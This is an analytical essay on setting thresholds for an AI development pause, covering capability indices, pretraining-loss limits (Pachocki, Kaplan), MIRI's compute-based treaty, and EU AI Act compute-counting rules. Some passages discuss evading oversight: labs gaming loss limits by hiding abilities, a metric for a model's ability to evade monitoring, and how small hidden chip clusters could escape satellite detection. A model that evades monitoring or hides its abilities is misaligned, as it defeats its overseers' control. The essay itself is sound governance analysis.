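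A deeper objection is that no scale of ability has equal steps. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. It could have chosen any other two numbers. The spacing between models is just as much a matter of convention, which a little algebra shows. Keep a at 1, and define u = e^θ and v = e^b. The formula becomes

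P = u / (u + v)

Ability measured as u predicts exactly the same scores as ability measured as θ, so no test result can show which scale is correct. Three models at 1, 2 and 3 on the θ scale are equally far apart, but on the u scale they are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The step from the middle model to the strongest is then almost three times the step from the weakest to the middle.

Stretching the scale hardly matters for a fixed limit, because the limit moves with the models and the same models remain above it. It does matter if a drafter wants to raise the limit by five points a year, or promises that a rule will halve the rate of progress. Ten points also may not add the same amount of danger at 150 as at 130.

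The choice of benchmarks also affects the ranking. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An index built mostly from mathematics and code could miss a model that was unusually good at another subject, such as biology.

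### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which needs no test questions, and use it in shared safety standards. Under his proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone.

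Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss for that token is −ln p. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over a large amount of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 40% the loss would be 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 2 and 2.5 in these two cases. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

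Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, and predicting a wide variety of text requires some grasp of what the text is about. On this view, most other AI techniques use intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

Loss has some advantages over test scores as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on prompts or tools. Developers can forecast it by training a series of small models and extending the trend to the large one. They can also measure it during the large run and stop at the limit, whereas a finished assistant's score also depends on later post-training.

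To avoid leaked data, OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. In an interview about GPT-4.5, excerpted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, its staff called this code "a very good held out", meaning text they could be sure the model had not seen. Because the code is unpublished, however, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Different labs' figures are hard to compare, because the result depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens. The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Nobody knows how low loss can go. And a loss figure has no obvious connection to any particular dangerous ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*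 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by preparing a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. The lack of a link to specific abilities makes it harder to decide when a limit should begin, but this doesn't much concern them because they believe there are already enough reasons to slow down.

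### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which companies normally keep secret. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

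Suppose the drafters of a limit allow some room for development by setting it 0.05 below the loss of the best existing model. Developers would need more than two years to reach it at the earlier rate, but less than four months at the 2026 rate.

The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that publicly known events largely explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so its model of March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research with a large amount of unused compute. On this account, some of the steep fall was OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow once it has caught up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it. Mowshowitz also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its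 sample of unseen text is small.

Epoch AI dates the capabilities index's acceleration to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. From then on, the index's top score rose almost twice as fast as before. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, the index showed no matching change in trend. As a possible explanation, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which a measure of next-token prediction would not capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

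### Kaplan's comparison of loss and ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important problem is that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much this can matter. The figures in the table come from a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and differ slightly from Epoch AI's. The last two columns apply hypothetical limits of 0.89 for loss and 140 for the index score.

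| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Loss may not go below 0.89 | Score may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. The index limit would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5. OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly by making it larger, which lowered its loss. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This training raised the index score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss changed by only 0.002.

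Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that loss is easy to game. A lab can make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. It could game an index of test scores too, but it would lose more by doing so, because customers notice when a model does badly on practical tasks but never see its pretraining loss.

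A limit on pretraining would also encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares this worry and expects such a shift to make models less well aligned with what people want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

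Kaplan still does not prefer a compute threshold, and the same article calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". A better training method lowers a model's loss even if the compute stays the same, so a loss limit captures some progress that a compute threshold misses. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

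### Which models a loss limit would stop

The gap between loss and ability is even wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI's index score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else that OpenAI released over those years, including the first models to reason at length. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this.

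The same limit would be much more restrictive now. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. He describes a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal OpenAI model. A limit set at GPT-5.2's level would have stopped GPT-6.2, and one set at GPT-6.2's level would stop its successor.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose loss anyone can measure, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's index score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight score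 rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss, with a 95% confidence range of 35% to 75%.

If that result carries over to the frontier labs, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially since labs under a limit would put all their effort into post-training and computation when the model is used, which would tend to make the limit less effective than the estimate suggests. "Half the speed" also refers only to points on this index, which are not equal steps in any deeper sense. The study weakens one objection to OpenAI's chart, that measuring loss on code favors recent models because developers have trained them on more code. Ivanov's results were nearly the same for code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

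### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which labs would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

Larsen and colleagues agree with Kaplan that labs could game a limit based on prediction loss. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities that a company had deliberately hidden. Even competent auditors might struggle to tell what counts as gaming, because a lab can have ordinary technical reasons for a change that also raises its measured loss. Larsen and colleagues still think loss is harder to game than a requirement for companies to argue convincingly that their models are safe, because loss is at least a concrete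 number.

A more serious problem could be that a limit on prediction loss doesn't cover every way of making AI more capable. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a system better than any human AI researcher. That system could then probably build more capable ones without breaking the limit. Unless the limit also restricted research into training methods, labs would build up a stock of methods they had discovered but not yet used.

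Larsen and colleagues argue for adopting the limit anyway because an imperfect standard can improve. They expect auditors to notice the most blatant gaming and standard-setters to amend the standard in response. Once labs had accepted one limit, limits on post-training could follow. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a weak standard might crowd out a better one, but they think the benefit of having a real standard outweighs that risk.

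This support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether labs have complied, and Pachocki's post does not name one. Mowshowitz expects problems if labs do not follow the spirit of the rules. A voluntary agreement can rely partly on goodwill because the labs that join it have chosen to slow down. A legal ban also covers companies that want to continue, so its inspectors would need access to each company's training code, data and unfinished models from the start.

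## Deciding where to set the limit

Most drafters of pause rules base the limit on training compute, but they agree much less on where to set it. The four draft agreements with fixed limits compared in *How to Catch a GPU* ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Even one drafter's proposals can differ widely. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Andrea Miotti, a co-author of *Taking control*, wanted in 2023 to reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for one multinational laboratory. Miotti's 2025 plan would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP.

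The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed argument for a specific limit. MIRI is a research group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

### MIRI's three limits

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test a planned model against that definition, so the treaty sets numerical limits on training and treats any unauthorised training beyond them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

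| Compute used | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval in advance and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | A ban |
| Post-training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | A ban |

At the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters, and 10^24 FLOP is enough for about 91 billion. The student's billion-parameter model described earlier would use about one-eightieth of the compute that requires approval. The company's model of the same size, trained on 9 trillion tokens, would need approval. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, would both be illegal.

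The post-training limit deals with models that predate the treaty. Developers have already released the parameters of many of these models, so the treaty cannot realistically stop people from using them. It could still stop anyone from greatly improving them through further training.

### Why MIRI's number is so low

MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. The ideal limit would therefore be just below the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Barnett (2026) adds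 in *The Closing Window* that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return.

MIRI thought that existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities. By late 2025, when it published its draft, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that AI was speeding up research inside the companies.

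There is now stronger evidence that AI can do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact share is uncertain. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. These abilities matter especially for a compute limit because a model that can do AI research may find ways to get more capability from the same compute.

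A third reason to set the limit low is that the treaty would take time to come into force. MIRI imagined one to two years. In that time, better methods and data would reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by a factor of three a year on the lowest estimate Barnett cites. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. About one of those years has passed without governments adopting the treaty.

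By April 2025 the largest public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times MIRI's limit, and MIRI did not consider that year's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. A ninefold allowance for delay explains only part of this margin, and the remaining factor of more than ten is purely a precaution.

MIRI is trying to prevent unacceptably dangerous models. It hopes these are well above today's best, but it does not know how far above, so it recommends a limit below the frontier. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might also want to stay below the frontier, because even small improvements in AI could eliminate jobs.

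MIRI admits that its thresholds are a gamble. The ban works only if nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be monitored, so MIRI is also betting that nobody could build a superintelligence with so little compute, even using methods discovered illegally afterwards.

### Which runs inspectors could notice

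A limit must be high enough that ordinary users do not cross it by accident, and that inspectors have some chance of noticing people who cross it on purpose. MIRI's draft tries to ensure both by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are.

MIRI calculated how far someone could get with 16 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. MIRI assumes 8-bit training at half the peak speed, so each chip delivers 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

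16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

The same cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP, where the approval range begins, in 7.3 days, so its owner could enter that range unnoticed. Reaching the banned range would take two years, and MIRI says a run of that length would be unprecedented and might attract attention.

The margin shrinks quickly as the hidden cluster gets larger. The table extends MIRI's calculation to other cluster sizes and limits. The last column comes from *How to Catch a GPU*, which examined what satellites could detect at each size.

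| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Nothing distinctive; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |

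A developer with 100 hidden chips, worth about $3 million, could break MIRI's ban in under four months. Breaking a ban at 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 chips, and satellites can usually find a site that large if the owner has not disguised it. Sales records also help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million may remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

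MIRI recognises that violations of a higher limit would be easier to detect, but chose not to give this much weight. It also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. The commenter thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for a superintelligence. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter thought a plan should not depend on one.

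According to Barnett, a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the limit are harmless. A lower limit makes the second condition easier to meet, but inspectors must then find smaller clusters. If a dangerous model can ever be trained on a cluster too small for inspectors to find, no limit will meet both conditions.

### What scaling laws leave out

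Developers routinely use scaling laws to predict how well a large model will do from the results of small ones. A regulator might hope to find the right limit in the same way. A typical scaling law has the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A/C^α, L is pretraining loss and C is training compute. E is the floor that loss cannot go below, however much compute is used, and the developer estimates the constants A and α from small runs. If α = 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%.

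To get a limit from this formula, a drafter would have to solve for C at the loss that makes a model dangerous, but nobody knows what that loss is. A scaling law predicts only loss, and MIRI mentions two ways of connecting loss to something more meaningful. One measures how hard it is to tell the model's text from human text, and the other relates loss or compute to benchmark scores. The second helps only if the benchmark reflects what a model can do in the real world, which is hard to ensure. Scaling laws for pretraining also don't account for the effects of reinforcement learning.

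Even a good guess at the loss at which a model becomes dangerous would give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach it. In the formula, C is proportional to the part of the loss above the floor raised to the power −1/α, which is −20 if α is 0.05. If the drafter's guess at that part is 10% too high, the compute estimate will be too low by a factor of nearly seven.

Scaling laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much this matters by training small models with different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. A scaling law fitted in 2019 would therefore have greatly overstated how much compute developers needed in 2025. Patel and Han used small runs and fairly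 easy tests, so the exact factors may not apply at the frontier. But Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026, which suggests that past trends are an unreliable guide there too.

MIRI thinks scaling laws could support firmer predictions during a halt if restrictions on research had stopped progress in methods and data. But drafters have to choose the first threshold before then.

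### The cost of each mistake

A lower limit is less likely to let a dangerous model through, but it stops more harmless ones. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and according to its notes, 50 to 100 existing models had been trained with more than that by mid-2025. MIRI thought none of them dangerous in the relevant sense, yet its ban would have prevented them all. It accepts that too low a limit would leave "a huge amount of value on the table".

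If the limit lets a dangerous model through, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Barnett points out that a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so anyone with access can copy them. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to its rivals. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use even small clusters, which is much harder than looking for large training runs.

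A simple calculation shows how the two costs determine the limit. Take models of a given size, and let p be the probability that such a model is dangerous. H is the harm it would do if dangerous, and B is the benefit it would bring if harmless. A ban on models of that size is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 10%. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the probability only has to be above 0.1%. MIRI thinks the harm could be the death of everyone, so a very small probability justifies a ban. Someone who expects at worst a serious but recoverable accident would accept a higher probability, and so a higher limit. Two drafters could therefore agree about what a given amount of compute can produce and still choose very different limits.

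On its own, this argument could justify almost any limit, because the probability of danger is never exactly zero. Experience with existing models narrows the range. MIRI observes that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, so p is presumably very low at that size if methods stay the same. But people have also used models above 10^25 FLOP since 2023 without a catastrophe, which is an argument for a limit much closer to the frontier than MIRI's. MIRI's best reply is that methods will change while governments negotiate. In the 2026 conference version of the draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add that waiting would let AI chips spread further and give states time to build secret facilities.

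High limits already miss some important models. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with no more than 10^26 FLOP. A ban at 10^26, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would have allowed all of those. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considers this bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

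### How many models a limit covers

The limit also determines how much work an agency would have. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed various limits by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

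Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. They ran a simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing models at random from each size range until they had used up that range's share. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

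| Limit | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These figures are running totals. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so an agency with a fixed limit would have more new models to handle each year.

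Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Epoch AI's database covers only notable models, which biases the forecasts downward, especially for smaller models. Near the frontier the forecasts may be too high, since Kaplan says that public estimates have typically overstated the compute behind Claude models.

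The forecasts also describe a world without a pause. Kumar and Manning do not count models that developers never release, but an agency would receive applications for those too. On the other hand, developers that expected a refusal might not apply.

Historical figures give a rough idea of how many more models a lower limit would cover. By the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database contained 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Each tenfold reduction in the limit therefore multiplied the count by roughly three to five. The true increase was probably larger, because the database misses many small models.

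### Limits relative to the largest run

A drafter can keep the workload steady by defining the limit relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the limit would be reset every three months and would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the start of the period. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The forecast is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 35 models for 2028.

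A relative limit suits rules meant to focus on a few leading developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the 10^26 threshold as one that should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. A fixed limit soon falls far behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would increase it a thousandfold in five years.

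A limit set relative to the largest training run so far is much less suitable for a rule meant to prevent dangerous models. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the largest run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so developers need approval above 5 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises to 5 × 10^26. A model of 10^26 FLOP no longer needs approval, although it is no safer than before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that progress in methods reduces the compute needed for a highly capable model, so a limit based on danger would have to fall. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of limit depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

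A relative limit, such as a ban on training any model within a factor of ten of the largest, would stop moving once it took effect, because nobody could set a new record. Developers would have a reason to rush through one enormous run before the ban began, since a bigger record would mean a higher limit. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A fixed number is better for a pause, even though it will need revision.

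### Whether any number is arbitrary

Critics of thresholds often say that any number is arbitrary. Defenders usually reply that speed limits and drug doses are also set under uncertainty.

The reply works well against one version of the objection, that a model just above the line is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. The same is true of a car just over the speed limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that nearly every field of policy uses thresholds. An exact number also prevents arguments about what a vaguer rule means. MIRI's draft gives the example of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. States have even agreed to limits below what they already had, as in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

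A harder version of the objection is that nobody can show why the limit should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^26. The comparison with speed limits is weaker here, because governments can count crashes at different speeds, and drug companies can test different doses, but nobody has comparable data linking training compute to catastrophic harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it an unverified assumption that existing thresholds separate high-risk systems from safer ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds at all, and suggests studying thresholds that combine compute with test results. The treaties MIRI cites show that governments can agree on such limits but, as the draft itself says, they don't show that the limits will work.

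The first human trial of a new drug is a closer comparison. Researchers have no human data, so they start well below the dose that animals tolerated. MIRI similarly sets its limit below the size of models that have not yet caused a catastrophe. This is a defensible way to choose a starting limit, but it does not show that the limit is correct.

In a drug trial, researchers raise the dose in steps and watch the patients, so their first guess at a safe dose matters less as evidence accumulates. A training ban produces no evidence about models above the limit, because nobody is allowed to train them. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this by having officials evaluate models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and adjust the limits in response. Those evaluations could show that the limit is too high, if models below it turn out to be dangerous, but they would be much less useful for showing that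 it is too low.

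## Deciding which computation counts

A limit of 10^25 FLOP is ambiguous unless the rule states which computation to count. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates the total for one training run, but few current models come from a single run. Developers often generate part of the training text with other models, start from the parameters of an older model, and finish with several rounds of post-training. Whether the rule counts these steps can change a model's total by a factor of nearly twenty, as an example below shows.

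Measurement error is small by comparison. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the European Commission's research service on how to count computation in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They compared 23 pairs of estimates, each with one estimate based on hardware and one based on parameters. The estimates in a pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

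### The EU's counting rules

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Its preamble adds that this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission made this a general rule for the 10^25 threshold, under which developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

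| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and all later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training older models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that grade answers | No |
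| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The Commission uses a narrower definition for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The guidelines therefore use "training compute" in two senses, and a drafter who borrowed the term without defining it would leave developers to guess which one applied.

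These answers do not seem to have changed. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline mainly describe later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The counting rules are less secure because they appear only in guidelines, which do not bind developers and which the Commission can amend or withdraw without new legislation.

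### Post-training

A few years ago, it hardly mattered whether a rule counted post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, post-training took about 20% of the total compute. They say they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

Even a small amount of post-training can change a model considerably. In one experiment, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with about 2% of the original training compute. A rule should count post-training, but the number of FLOP will be a poor measure of how much the model improved.

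In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and then learns from them, so regulators must also decide whether to count the computation used to produce the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. A rule that counted only the training step would have left out more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the program's games depended on its ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

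Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from the compute count, because it is hard to separate from other training and can itself make a model more capable. But counting it has a drawback under a ban that it doesn't have under a reporting duty, because a developer close to the limit would have to give up some capability for every FLOP it used for safety training.

The count also continues after release. The Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold months after people start using it. Under the AI Act, the company then has to notify the Commission. A pause rule would have to state whether a routine update to a product already in use needs approval.

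### Synthetic data and merged models

If a developer generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count the computation used to generate public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the web. Two identical models can therefore have different totals, depending on whether the synthetic text they were trained on was public.

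The Commission's advisers, Erben and colleagues, had proposed a different test, under which a computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or produces inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic text does neither, since a developer can store the text and use it for any number of models, much like text by human authors. They also doubted that anyone could add up the compute used to generate synthetic data. UltraFeedback, for example, is a dataset of answers written by 17 AI models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. But the advisers acknowledged that the Act's preamble explicitly includes synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the preamble.

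The Commission's choice is better suited to a pause, because generating good training text can take more computation than training on it. An awkward result is that if a developer trains five models on the same private dataset, each model's total includes all the computation used to produce that dataset.

There is a similar disagreement over merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up their compute, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, here 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not increase ability in proportion to their total compute. They would reconsider if developers began to exploit this rule.

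### Distillation and abandoned runs

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission counts the computation used to train the small model and to generate private text with the large one, but not the computation that trained the large model. Erben and colleagues also exclude the large model's training computation, because nobody can say how much of it contributed to the quality of the model's outputs.

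This is probably the most important omission in the EU's rules, because the small model may owe much of its ability to a training run that its total doesn't include. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lists distillation among the techniques that may soon make FLOP thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

Leaving out failed experiments is easier to defend. A company may run hundreds of them, and they improve the final model only through what its researchers learn. There is no sensible way to divide their compute among the models that benefit. But the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the market, whereas a pause applies to training itself. A pause rule should therefore count each experiment's compute separately, so that a run above the limit is illegal even if the developer later discards the model.

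### Changes by another company

If another company modifies a model, the Commission considers that company the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cutoff for modifying it is about 10^24 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't.

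The European Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. Its FAQ says the limit is high so that most developers can build on existing models without extra duties.

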